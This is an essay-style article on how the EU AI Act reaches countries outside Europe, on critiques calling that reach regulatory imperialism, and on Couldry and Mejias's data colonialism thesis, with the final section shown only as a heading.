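# Regulatory imperialism critiques of exporting the EU AI Act

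## How the EU AI Act reaches countries outside Europe

The EU AI Act is a 2024 regulation that sets duties for the makers and users of AI according to the risk of each use. It binds some companies outside Europe, and lawmakers elsewhere have used it as a model. Critics call this regulatory imperialism, meaning that a powerful jurisdiction imposes its rules on people who had no say in them and may be harmed by them. Some critics tie it to data colonialism, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's thesis that companies now appropriate human life as data much as colonisers appropriated land. How well either charge fits depends partly on how European rules spread. They reach other countries in several ways, and the EU controls only some of them.

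### What the Act requires, and when

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The EU bans practices at the highest level outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the second level, but only under the Act's heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a surgical robot (Annex I), or if Annex III lists its purpose, as it does for credit scoring and sorting job applications. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document it, log its operation and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and image generators mostly carry lighter transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into the lowest level,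 which carries almost no duties.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, because they cannot be classified by a single use. Guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirms that the rules cover any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks". Most of these providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to do so.

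Under Chapter XII of the Act, a company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches the ceiling is €15 million or 3%, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). The same ceiling applies to makers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission can fine under *Article 101*. The limit is normally the higher of the two amounts, but the lower for small firms. Because the percentage is based on worldwide turnover, a large company with modest European sales can face a fine far out of proportion to those sales.

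The current timetable comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU enacted in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; Commission enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
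| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, the heaviest part of the Act, from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. It also softened a duty to train staff in AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component and left most of the rules on AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery law. A company that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the EU market before the duties apply may keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A foreign firm with a finished product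 therefore has some reason to enter the EU market before December 2027.

### Four routes out of Europe

People often use "Brussels effect" for any influence EU law has abroad. In *EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf finds this too loose and distinguishes four things the term is used to describe.

One route is extraterritorial application, where EU law binds someone abroad. Article 2 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based. It also covers providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". *Recital 22*, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles and is available on the European Commission's site, gives the reason for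 this second rule. Without the rule, a European company could send data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor run a high-risk system there, and get the results back without the system ever entering Europe. This is the only one of the four routes that exposes a foreign firm to an EU fine, and EU legislators chose it deliberately.

Companies may follow EU rules outside Europe even when no law requires them to. A multinational that has rebuilt a product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. This is the de facto Brussels effect, which is mainly what the law professor Anu Bradford meant when she coined the term. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, places it between cooperation and coercion, since foreign companies would often prefer another rule but adjust because losing the European market would cost more. She rejects the word "imperialism" for this,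 arguing that the EU was mostly building its own internal market.

The AI Act can also spread by emulation, when another country's legislature writes similar rules into its own law. Greenleaf gives Chile as an example, and points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since May 2018, owes much of its worldwide influence to this kind of copying, which is distinct from Bradford's market mechanism. Bradford's theory does include a de jure effect, in which exporters first adapt to EU rules and then lobby their home governments to impose the same rules on domestic competitors. There has hardly been time for this to happen with high-risk AI. A government that copied the high-risk duties before December 2027 did so before any company had to comply with them in Europe, so imitation or persuasion is a likelier explanation than lobbying by firms that had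 already paid to comply.

Greenleaf's remaining route is through international agreements, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. A country that adopts one of these may indirectly adopt European ideas.

Diplomacy, aid and trade terms can play a part in any item on this list. Bradford distinguishes these political means, which range from persuasion to coercion, from the market effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, treat trade rules as one of several reasons why another state might copy the AI Act. The GDPR has a formal instrument of this kind, the adequacy decision, in which the Commission rules that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. The AI Act has no equivalent, so any such pressure has to come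 through trade negotiations or aid programmes, where it is harder to see. Two countries can pass nearly identical AI laws, one because its legislators admired the European text and the other because a trade deal depended on it, and nobody could tell from the statutes which was which.

### Bradford's five conditions, applied to AI

Bradford's market mechanism requires five conditions: a large market, regulatory capacity, strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products that a company cannot sensibly vary by market. In 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, two forecasts applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the EU's regime, above all through large US technology companies with high-risk systems. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, expected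 a more limited effect. Some of the detail in both forecasts is now out of date, but each condition can still be checked.

Bradford judges the size of the EU market by how much a company sells there compared with elsewhere. American car makers, who sold almost no cars in the EU, hardly reacted to its directive on scrapped vehicles, while Korean and Japanese makers with a strong European business adapted. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the AI companies that serve them are largely multinationals, so the market is big enough to give those companies a reason to adapt. It gives no such reason to a firm in Accra or Lima whose customers are all local. The market effect can therefore reach poorer countries mainly through the products that big foreign companies sell there, and much less through pressure on local developers.

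Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to impose costly penalties for breaking them. Siegmann and Anderljung counted this in the EU's favour, but the record since then is uneven. The Act relies on technical standards that tell providers of high-risk systems how to comply, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of these standards came out only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The EU cited this delay and the slow creation of national authorities in the Omnibus as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The EU is better equipped to regulate general-purpose models, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers since August. The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to impose daily penalty payments on companies it supervises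 if they refuse an inspection or withhold information.

A company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others too, so companies would have no reason to apply European rules abroad if they were laxer than those elsewhere. Whether the Omnibus made the Act less strict is disputed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release presented the changes as helping companies while leaving the main provisions in place. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, agrees that little changed but objects to this. Her *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. On either view, the high-risk rules remain strict on paper. But because they start in December 2027, exporters have less reason to rebuild products in 2026, and after two postponements companies may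 wait for a third.

Bradford uses "immobile targets" to mean consumers, as opposed to capital. A company can move its headquarters or stock listing to escape a rule, but it cannot move Europe's consumers. This holds well for AI, and the output rule in Article 2 strengthens it, because moving servers abroad does not exempt a company whose system's output is used in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung add that compliance may make a product more expensive or worse, and if European customers then buy much less of it, the market shrinks and leaving becomes more attractive.

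The last condition matters most, and whether it is met varies by product. Engler's example of an indivisible product is LinkedIn. Its systems for placing job advertisements and recommending candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe will tend to affect everyone. By contrast, a developer who builds hiring software for separate employers already makes different models for different jobs and languages, and can follow the AI Act for the European ones alone. Logging might spread to all of them, since it costs little once the code is written, whereas human oversight and careful data cleaning cost money each time. Engler expected a clear effect on AI inside regulated products because factory goods are less flexible than code, but he thought foreign companies and governments would help shape that effect through the standards bodies. He also expected websites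 to label chatbots worldwide, because a label is trivial to add.

Siegmann and Anderljung reasoned in much the same way. They expected a de facto effect for medical devices and some worker-management systems, because offering a separate non-European version might require companies to split the product early in development and maintain two sets of software. They thought the effect was less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The two forecasts differ more in emphasis than in substance, so labelling one "strong" and the other "limited" overstates the difference.

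It is not yet clear whether companies will apply the AI Act's rules worldwide or only in the EU. They can certainly divide AI products by market. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. Its objection at the time was mostly to data protection law, so the case is better evidence that companies can divide products by market than of the AI Act's effects. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reported research on companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures. Nearly half of these companies have no legal obligation to follow it. This is evidence that the Act has influence where it has no legal force, but it is weaker evidence that products have changed, since a company can cite a law in a report with almost no effort. The figure also leaves out every company that does not mention the Act. Whether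 firms will extend the expensive high-risk duties to customers outside Europe cannot be properly tested until those duties apply.

### A hiring tool in Nairobi

If a small firm in Nairobi makes software that ranks job applicants, its product is of a kind that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk.

If the firm sells only to Kenyan employers who hire in Kenya, the AI Act does not bind it, because it has placed nothing on the EU market and nobody in the EU uses its rankings. Kenyan law governs the product. European rules may still affect the firm indirectly, for instance if it builds on an American general-purpose model designed with EU requirements in mind, a possibility Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw.

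Now an employer in Lyon buys a licence. The Nairobi firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market. From 2 December 2027 it must meet the full set of duties, including risk management, technical documentation, an assessment that the system conforms to the Act, and a representative inside the EU. The employer has separate duties as deployer. If the firm had sold the same version in Europe before that date, it could carry on without the new duties until it significantly redesigned the software. The fine for a breach would be smaller than the headline figures because the lower ceiling applies to small firms. With a turnover of €1 million, the firm could pay at most 3% of that, or €30,000. Compliance work is probably the greater burden, because much of it costs the same regardless of the number of customers. Whether Kenyan job applicants would benefit from that work depends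 on the firm. By Engler's reasoning, it might keep logs for all its customers but carry out the more expensive checks only for the Lyon employer.

The firm could also keep the software at home and sell only the results. Suppose a Dutch recruitment agency sends it a batch of applications and receives a ranked list. The software never enters the EU, but Article 2 still applies because the agency uses the output there. This is close to the outsourcing case in Recital 22. The case is harder if a Kenyan subsidiary ranks applicants for a local post and then, without telling the firm, forwards the list to its German parent company, which makes the choice. Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the Union, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there, which would exclude a firm that never expected the list to leave Kenya. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but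 not to override it, so the firm could not safely rely on the recital's narrower wording. It might instead prohibit customers by contract from using the rankings in the EU.

In the final case, Kenya passes a law modelled on the AI Act. The firm that sells only at home now has duties much like those it would have in the EU, but under a Kenyan law that a Kenyan authority enforces and Kenya's parliament can amend or repeal. Complying with that law would not by itself satisfy the AI Act if the firm later exported to Europe, though the firm would already have done some of the work. This is the only one of the four cases in which a business with no connection to Europe has legal duties based on European ideas. Kenya's legislators are primarily responsible for those duties, and how much of that responsibility they share with the EU depends on whether anyone made the law a condition of trade or aid.

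## The charge that Europe imposes its rules

### From Microsoft to the AI Act

"Regulatory imperialism" began as a complaint on behalf of American companies. On 26 October 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* published an editorial under that title. Telos' *Normative Empire* recounts that it attacked the EU's antitrust case against Microsoft, its ban on poultry rinsed in chlorine, its REACH law on chemicals and its plan to make airlines pay for their effect on the climate. The newspaper used the phrase again in a January 2008 editorial, a few months after European judges upheld a €497 million fine on Microsoft. ITSSD's *Europe Wields Antitrust Law as an Imperialist Sword & Protectionist Shield* (2008) reprints the second editorial. ITSSD is the institute of Lawrence Kogan, an American critic of EU regulation who had made a similar charge in 2005. In a passage that Bradford quotes, he accused the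 EU of "environmental cultural imperialism" that would leave some people unable to feed themselves. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *U.S. Should Not Import European Laws* also credits Kogan with the slogan "regulation without representation".

In 2020 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applied the phrase "regulatory imperialism" to Latin America in a magazine article, "Resisting Europe's Regulatory Imperialism". In January 2026 ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* extended the charge to the AI Act. The supposed victims have changed from Microsoft to start-ups in Kenya and Brazil, but the proposed remedy is still less European-style regulation. The charge may still be true, but this pattern is a reason to read the evidence carefully.

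The charge combines three claims: that outsiders had no say in the rules, that the EU uses access to its market to coerce them, and that the rules suit poorer economies badly. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a country might freely choose a law that suits it badly.

### Who had a voice

In a review of Bradford's 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the spread of EU rules an affront to democracy. It argues that European regulators accept higher prices in return for supposed benefits to health, privacy or the environment, and that the market then extends this trade-off to people elsewhere who might have chosen differently. The reviewer complains that this does not trouble Bradford, who seems to think that morally superior standards justify bypassing the democratic process.

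Bradford had raised the objection briefly in her earlier article. She grants that Americans may find it disconcerting when unelected European officials decide how much protection American consumers need. She counters with an argument, which she attributes to others, that business interests have too much weight in American public life and that European rules may correct this by giving consumers more power. She does not take the question further. The same argument could apply to a poorer country whose legislature listens mainly to a few large firms. But it defends the EU's influence by its results, so it does not answer a complaint about who decides.

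Some foreigners do have influence in Brussels. Bradford points out that foreign companies have a strong reason to spend heavily on lobbying there because EU rules apply so widely. Lobbying gives Google some say in those rules, but it gives a software firm in Nairobi hardly any.

Exporters, however, normally have no vote on the rules of the countries they sell to. A Kenyan flower grower has no say in Japanese plant-health law, and few people would call that imperialism. The complaint is stronger when a multinational applies European rules worldwide, so that people who never deal with Europe live under them. It is weakest when a national legislature has copied the rules, because voters can hold their own representatives responsible.

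In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that complying with EU law does not amount to consenting to it. Meta, which earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe, adapts to EU law because fines and exclusion would cost it more, and its compliance doesn't show that the EU has a right to govern it. They trace the idea that a society must adopt European norms to count as legitimate to Francisco de Vitoria's defence of the Spanish conquest of the Americas, and they suspect that the pattern is returning in AI law. Their example is Brazil's AI bill, which shares so much vocabulary with the AI Act that they wonder how much of the bill is Brazilian.

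These critics' argument that Europe imposes its rules works for companies but not for Brazil. By their own test, power is legitimate when the people and their representative institutions authorise it, and Brazil's Senate voted for the bill. To show that Brazilians had not consented, the critics would need evidence of pressure on the senators, which the bill's similarity in wording to the EU AI Act does not provide.

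Mei and Broyde also read Bradford as arguing that worldwide compliance confirms the merit of European values. Like the Cato reviewer, they see her 2020 book as both describing and endorsing the Brussels effect. In her earlier article, however, Bradford expressly leaves open whether the effect is desirable, and warns that it would make global regulation inefficiently strict if other countries' rules were already about right.

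### Whether market access amounts to coercion

Bradford answers the charge of imperialism mainly by describing the EU's motives. In her account, the EU built its regulatory machinery because inconsistent national rules threatened to break up its single market. It added strict consumer and environmental rules to reassure Europeans that economic integration would not weaken their protection. It would have passed these laws whatever their effect abroad, and it fully noticed that effect only when trading partners complained. Its influence on other countries is therefore largely an "inadvertent by-product". Bradford also does not regard the effect as coercion, by which she means imposing rules through threats or sanctions.

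Critics can quote her own wording. She writes that the market creates "involuntary incentives" to adjust, that a dominant regulator leaves others no choice except to give up trade with Europe, and that the EU employs tools of "soft coercion" against its partners' preferences. She also admits other motives. When foreign competitors have to follow the same rules, European firms lose less by following them. The Commission, which has a small budget and no army, gains influence from regulation that it could not get in other ways. She thinks it plausible that such external goals have grown over time.

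EU leaders have said that they want to set rules for the world. Peter Mandelson, then trade commissioner, called exporting European standards "an increasingly important part of my job", according to the newsletter Know IP. According to ITIF, Commissioner Věra Jourová said when the GDPR took effect that the EU wanted to set the global standard for privacy, and Charles Michel, president of the European Council, told the Munich Security Conference in 2022 that European standards "tend to become global standards". None of these remarks was about AI, but they make it implausible to describe EU digital law since the GDPR as "inadvertent", and the AI Act's output rule is plainly deliberate.

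The by-product argument answers the accusation that the EU set out to dominate others, but not the criticism that the EU's size leaves them no real choice. An unplanned effect can constrain people as much as a planned one. The second criticism therefore depends less on the EU's motives than on what it demands and what happens to those who refuse.

A company that refuses to comply with the AI Act loses its European sales but keeps its other markets. That loss can be heavy, but any product-safety law has the same consequence, and no firm was ever entitled to sell hiring software in Lyon under Kenyan rules. The imbalance of power is still real. Bradford notes that the World Trade Organization (WTO) can authorise retaliation against the EU but cannot make it withdraw a measure. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing a WTO case over it, and accepted American sanctions. A small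 developing country that won a similar case would probably not dare to retaliate.

The early critics had also accused the EU of disguised protectionism. According to the Cato Institute's review, Bradford replies that EU competition law is hard on Europe's own large companies, and that the fines on Google and Amazon mostly helped smaller American rivals. The reviewer partly agrees, since American giants can afford compliance and fines that small European innovators cannot. The reviewer's best example of harm to poor countries is the EU's farm subsidies, which are not regulations but often price farmers in developing countries out of their own markets.

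### Adequacy decisions, and the AI Act's lack of them

The charge of coercion is much stronger against the GDPR's adequacy decisions, because there the EU makes demands of the state itself. To qualify, a country must offer data protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Japan already had a privacy law, but had to adopt supplementary rules for data from Europe. Without an adequacy decision, companies can still transfer data under contract clauses that the Commission has approved, or under internal corporate rules that regulators may take years to approve. ITIF cites research that found up to 14 percent more digital trade for countries with an adequacy decision. A government therefore has an economic reason to change its privacy law, which also applies to citizens who never deal with Europe.

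ITIF counted 16 adequacy decisions in force in 2025, and only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries in the Global South. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all adopted laws similar to the EU's without receiving one. ITIF concludes that the EU urges other countries to adopt its rules but rewards only major trading partners for doing so.

The count rose to three of 17 soon after it appeared, when the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Brazil on 26 January 2026, according to Kanstinger's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (2026). The Brazilian case supports parts of ITIF's argument and weakens others. Brazil had passed its privacy law in 2018, so it waited more than seven years. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, praised how closely that law followed the GDPR. The Board also wanted Brazil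 to clarify its concept of national security and state access to data in criminal investigations, according to MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions*. Those are sensitive matters for a foreign body to review. The decision also followed a trade agreement between the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur, according to European Interest's *The EU and Brazil agree to create the biggest area*. That fits ITIF's suspicion about trading partners, although the timing alone proves little. However, Brazil issued a matching decision about the EU, so the arrangement was not simply the "one-way street" that ITIF describes.

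ITIF's reasoning also has a problem. If the EU grants adequacy so rarely, the hope of getting it is a weak explanation for why so many governments have copied the GDPR. Some of them probably wanted a privacy law and copied the GDPR because it was already written.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, because access to the EU market depends on the AI system, not on the AI law of the country it comes from. The two provisions closest to adequacy are narrow. Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities that use AI in police and judicial cooperation with the EU, if their country has adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Article 39 allows testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to assess systems for the European market. Such an agreement would make exporting somewhat easier, and the country would not have to adopt the AI Act to get one.

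The best evidence of coercion in EU digital policy therefore concerns a mechanism that the AI Act lacks. As for pressure through trade or aid, ITIF lists European investments in Kenyan connectivity and in a submarine cable to Latin America, and thinks such ties probably encourage imitation. It does not show that the EU made any of these investments conditional on an AI law.

### ITIF's evidence on poorer economies

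The most detailed case that European rules harm poorer countries is a study by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. ITIF takes funding from large technology companies. The study uses figures from Google on Brazil, from Amazon's cloud business on Malaysia, and from Meta on what the metaverse might add to Indonesia's GDP to show what American platforms do for developing economies. It cites Atkinson's 2020 article for its statement that others "rightly criticize" the EU for coercion. Each figure needs checking, though its source doesn't make it wrong.

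The largest losses are for South Africa and Indonesia. According to the study, between 2013 and 2018 restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1 percent and its productivity by 3.7 percent, and raised prices by 1.9 percent. The figures for Indonesia are 7.8, 3.2 and 1.6 percent. Both sets of figures come from an earlier ITIF report, published in 2021, and are estimates of the restrictions' effect, since both economies grew in those years. The GDPR applied only from May 2018, so laws copied from it can explain little of a loss that began in 2013. The same research found rising restrictions in China and Russia, which no one thinks were copied from the EU.

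Kenya's privacy regulator reported a resource gap of 76 percent under its plan for 2022 to 2025, which ITIF takes to mean that it had barely a quarter of what its mandate required. This is good evidence that a government can import a law without the means to enforce it, but it does little to show that the law burdens business, because a regulator without staff cannot enforce much. Cape Verde's regulator authorised more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and imposed no fines. ITIF remarks that across Africa such transfers "continue much as before", with added paperwork. The paperwork wastes money and officials' time, but the continued transfers fit poorly with the study's main argument that GDPR-style laws cut countries off from the benefits of moving data across borders.

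By 2021, 17 Western firms were selling privacy technology in Brazil, up from zero, compared with four Brazilian firms. ITIF concludes that Brazil's privacy law mostly benefited foreigners. The figures don't measure sales or market share, and it is unclear how the four Brazilian firms would have done without the law, which created much of the demand for their products. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a company that has already built compliance software for Europe has a head start wherever a similar law appears. The same could easily happen with AI audits.

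Much of the remaining evidence is about Europe. Compared with American firms, EU firms reduced data storage by 26 percent and data processing by 15 percent because of the GDPR, and European profits fell by an average of 8.1 percent. ITIF infers that poorer countries, with smaller firms and weaker institutions, must suffer more, but its study does not measure whether they do. For the general principle that poorer countries should regulate less strictly, the study cites a single 1995 article on economic growth and the environment.

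The study's pages on the AI Act offer even less evidence. They rely on objections from xAI, Meta and a former head of Google, on product delays in Europe, and on legal criticism of the Act's approach to risk. They give no estimate of what a similar AI law has cost any country in the Global South, and such an estimate would hardly be possible yet. The study lists 21 countries that had adopted or proposed some form of EU-style digital rules by August 2025, but for AI it discusses only Brazil, Peru and Turkey. It reports that South Africa and India chose other approaches, and concedes that conformity to the EU is "no longer essential" in AI. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the EU compels countries to follow it.

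The EU's own postponement of the high-risk duties is better evidence of the poor fit. A government that copied those duties on the original timetable would have needed technical standards and supervisors that the EU did not have ready, and with a fraction of the EU's budget, it would have had more trouble finding them. This is an argument against copying the whole Act, but it does not show that the EU imposed anything.

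ITIF recommends that developing countries cooperate regionally and look to voluntary arrangements such as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum's Cross-Border Privacy Rules. ITIF criticized the EU's adequacy decisions for covering only two countries in the Global South, but only two of the nine economies where it says the Asia-Pacific system operates, Mexico and the Philippines, clearly belong to the Global South.

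### Making unilateral rules more considerate

Regulatory imperialism can be remedied without regulating less. In *Global regulatory competition on digital rights and data protection*, the legal scholar Gürkan Çapar (2022) accepts that large powers will keep making rules that affect other countries, because the realistic alternative for data is often no regulation at all. He objects that these powers disregard outsiders, and he finds this as much in the United States as in the EU. His American example is the CLOUD Act, which requires other governments to meet its terms through a bilateral agreement if they want access to data held in the United States. The GDPR and the CLOUD Act protect different interests, but both in effect force other countries to align with terms that one side has written.

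Çapar calls the European version a new form of Eurocentrism. Europe once expanded and conquered, he argues, but now it withdraws behind high standards and admits those who meet them. This is closer to exclusion than to the extraction that critics of data colonialism describe. He particularly blames the EU's highest court for coming close to treating "adequate" protection as identical to the EU's own. The EU also tends to assess the effects of its laws only at home. When it took measures against unsustainable fishing, for example, it did not assess the harm to small fisheries in the Faroe Islands. Its restrictions on seal products show that it can do better, since they exempt seals hunted by Inuit communities.

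Çapar instead proposes mutual recognition, in which the EU would accept a foreign law that gives sufficient protection, even if it differs from EU law. His model is a long exchange between courts. In 1974 Germany's constitutional court announced that it would keep reviewing European law for as long as Europe lacked adequate protection of fundamental rights. In 1986 it found that the protection had become substantially equivalent and stopped its reviews, on condition that the protection remained so. Neither side had to copy the other, and each had time to adjust.

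He was writing about data protection, but the idea can apply to the AI Act. Article 39 would not satisfy him, because foreign testing bodies would still assess systems against European requirements. Full mutual recognition would mean that the EU accepted, say, a hiring tool that had passed a Brazilian assessment under Brazilian law. The EU would have to trust Brazil's regulators, and European job applicants might have weaker protection if that trust was misplaced. This is a serious drawback, and Çapar does not say in the article where the threshold should lie.

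Mutual recognition also does nothing for a country without an AI law of its own. Guatemala is one. It has signed a regional declaration on AI principles, but it has no statute for the EU to recognise, and its few AI exporters would simply have to meet the European requirements. Critics who write from Guatemala's position ask the EU for five guardrails instead. They want it to:

- limit its regulatory power by universal rights, rather than pursue digital sovereignty for its own sake
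- estimate the economic burden on third countries before it legislates
- develop standards together with those countries
- take account of their different social and economic conditions
- reduce the environmental damage from digital equipment, a concern that has more to do with 5G networks than with AI

Of these, the estimate of foreign costs would be the easiest to introduce, because the Commission already prepares impact assessments for its major proposals and would only have to widen them. Although it would not give Guatemalans a vote, it would produce figures that neither the EU nor its critics have so far supplied on what the AI Act costs firms in poorer countries.

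## Data colonialism and the decolonial critique

Nick Couldry, a media theorist at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York, set out the data colonialism thesis in their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. They criticize companies for taking data, whereas critics of regulatory imperialism focus on who writes the rules. Other writers have since used the language of colonialism to criticize EU law, but much of what they say does not follow from the original thesis.

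### How companies take data

Obia's (2022) review of the book quotes its definition of data colonialism, which stresses that the extraction never stops and that its purpose is profit. Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, reject the slogan that data is the new oil. Oil exists before anyone drills for it, but data about people exists only after someone has arranged their lives so as to record them, as when a phone tracks a walk to work.

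They call these arrangements "data relations", meaning the ties between people and institutions that make recording routine, such as accepting an app's tracking in order to use it. They expect data relations to become as ordinary as labour relations. People sold their work under industrial capitalism, but now daily life also becomes an input to production. One person deleting an app does little to change this.

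Couldry and Mejias call the companies that collect data the "social quantification sector". It includes device makers such as Apple and Samsung, platforms such as Google and Alibaba, data brokers such as Acxiom and China's TalkingData, and ordinary firms that monitor their own warehouses. According to Obia, their book treats China's mix of state and corporate surveillance as the most advanced case. This breadth separates their account from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which they read as blaming a few rogue companies that reform could correct.

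The last element is a way of reasoning that justifies the taking. Couldry and Mejias illustrate it with Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who defended the conquest of the Americas. They treat him as unusually frank in arguing that Europeans' superior science, including their maps, gave them a title to the land they occupied. They see the same reasoning in the claim that only Big Data can bring humanity to a higher state of knowledge, which would entitle companies to record everyone.

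They insist that they use "colonialism" literally, although the scholars who introduced the term "data colonialism" in 2016 meant it as a metaphor. They mean colonialism's historical function of seizing resources, making the seizure seem normal, and so feeding the growth of industrial capitalism. They expect data to feed a further stage of capitalism but admit that nobody can yet describe its form, which makes this part of the thesis hard to test.

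### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) answer several critics, including Segura and Waisbord, who objected that data companies do not use the brutal violence of colonial conquest and that "data extractivism" would be a more accurate term than "data colonialism". Couldry and Mejias concede the difference but deny that it matters much, arguing that law and "scientific" data collection took over much of the role of violence as colonial societies developed. They see the core of colonialism as a claim by a few to the world's resources, presented as universal reason.

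This shows that colonial rule had many tools, but those tools worked on peoples whom armies had already subdued. The reply also does not address the difference between losing land and losing data. A farmer who loses land can no longer farm it, while a person whose phone reports their location loses nothing so tangible. Couldry and Mejias argue that the loss occurs when constant monitoring invades the "space of the self", the minimum of personal integrity that someone needs to be a self at all. That is a serious harm, though it looks more like the harm of surveillance than the loss of land. Whether data colonialism is literally colonialism therefore depends largely on whether one defines colonialism by its economic function or by conquest and foreign rule.

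Segura and Waisbord also doubted that Latin America had the digital infrastructure for data extraction on the European or American scale. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism may spread unevenly, but point out that China reached that scale in less than half a century and that American companies are building the missing connections.

Another group of critics thinks the data colonialism thesis blurs the difference between North and South. Couldry and Mejias hold that companies can colonise human life anywhere, including in Western countries that once had colonies. Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré had warned against "data universalism", which ignores how the effects of data differ with place, class and race. They accept the idea of data colonialism, but other scholars have used their warning to criticise it. Couldry and Mejias answer that companies make the same claims everywhere,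 so the companies' opponents need a general theory too. They add that the consequences are worst where extraction combines with the legacy of earlier colonialism.

That answer is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to use against the EU. If Europeans are among the colonised, a European law that restrains the companies is at least partly a defence. A rival theory, Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism", keeps the distinction between North and South by concentrating on American technology companies in southern Africa, but it still criticises American business rather than the EU.

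In 2017, the sociologist Antonio Casilli argued that loose talk of colonialism treats countries with a colonial past as victims of outside power with no capacity to act. His criticism applies less to Couldry and Mejias than to some critics of the AI Act.

### The GDPR and a "liveable" order

Couldry and Mejias see the GDPR as a real challenge to the companies, at least symbolically. Its opening sentence makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, which contradicted the prevailing view that companies can process data and nobody can object. They trace its influence in two United Nations reports on digital privacy. The 2014 report dealt almost entirely with state surveillance, while the 2018 report discussed corporate data collection and in effect encouraged governments to adopt something like the GDPR. ITIF counts this kind of spread as harm, but Couldry and Mejias complain that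 the law does not go far enough.

They object mainly to the GDPR's reliance on consent, which they call its basic principle. A company can combine harmless-looking data about many people and infer things that none of them agreed to reveal, so no individual can know what they are consenting to. They overstate the role of consent, which is one of six legal grounds for processing data; a company may also rely, for example, on its own "legitimate interests". If anything, this supports their wider argument that data law takes continuous collection for granted and regulates what happens afterwards. For the same reason, they want to go further than the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who proposes barriers against combining data sets. They also oppose paying people for their data, because payment would make the collection look legitimate.

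The word "liveable" in Couldry and Mejias's title comes from their reading of the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In that reading, a great economic change first remakes society to fit the new economy, and society then responds with rules that make the change bearable. Factory laws, for instance, shortened the working day but left the factory system in place. Couldry and Mejias accept that legal reform must play some part in dealing with data, but they fear that it will merely get people used to the new order.

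Couldry and Mejias were not writing about the AI Act, but their test is easy to apply to it. The Act mainly regulates what an AI system is for and how its provider builds it. It has few rules on whether anyone should have collected the data in the first place. Its duty to use representative data could even give providers a reason to collect more from groups missing from their records. However, it bans one form of collection outright, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. By Couldry and Mejias's standard, then, most of the Act makes extraction liveable, which still has some value, as the shorter working day did.

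### Turning the charge against Europe

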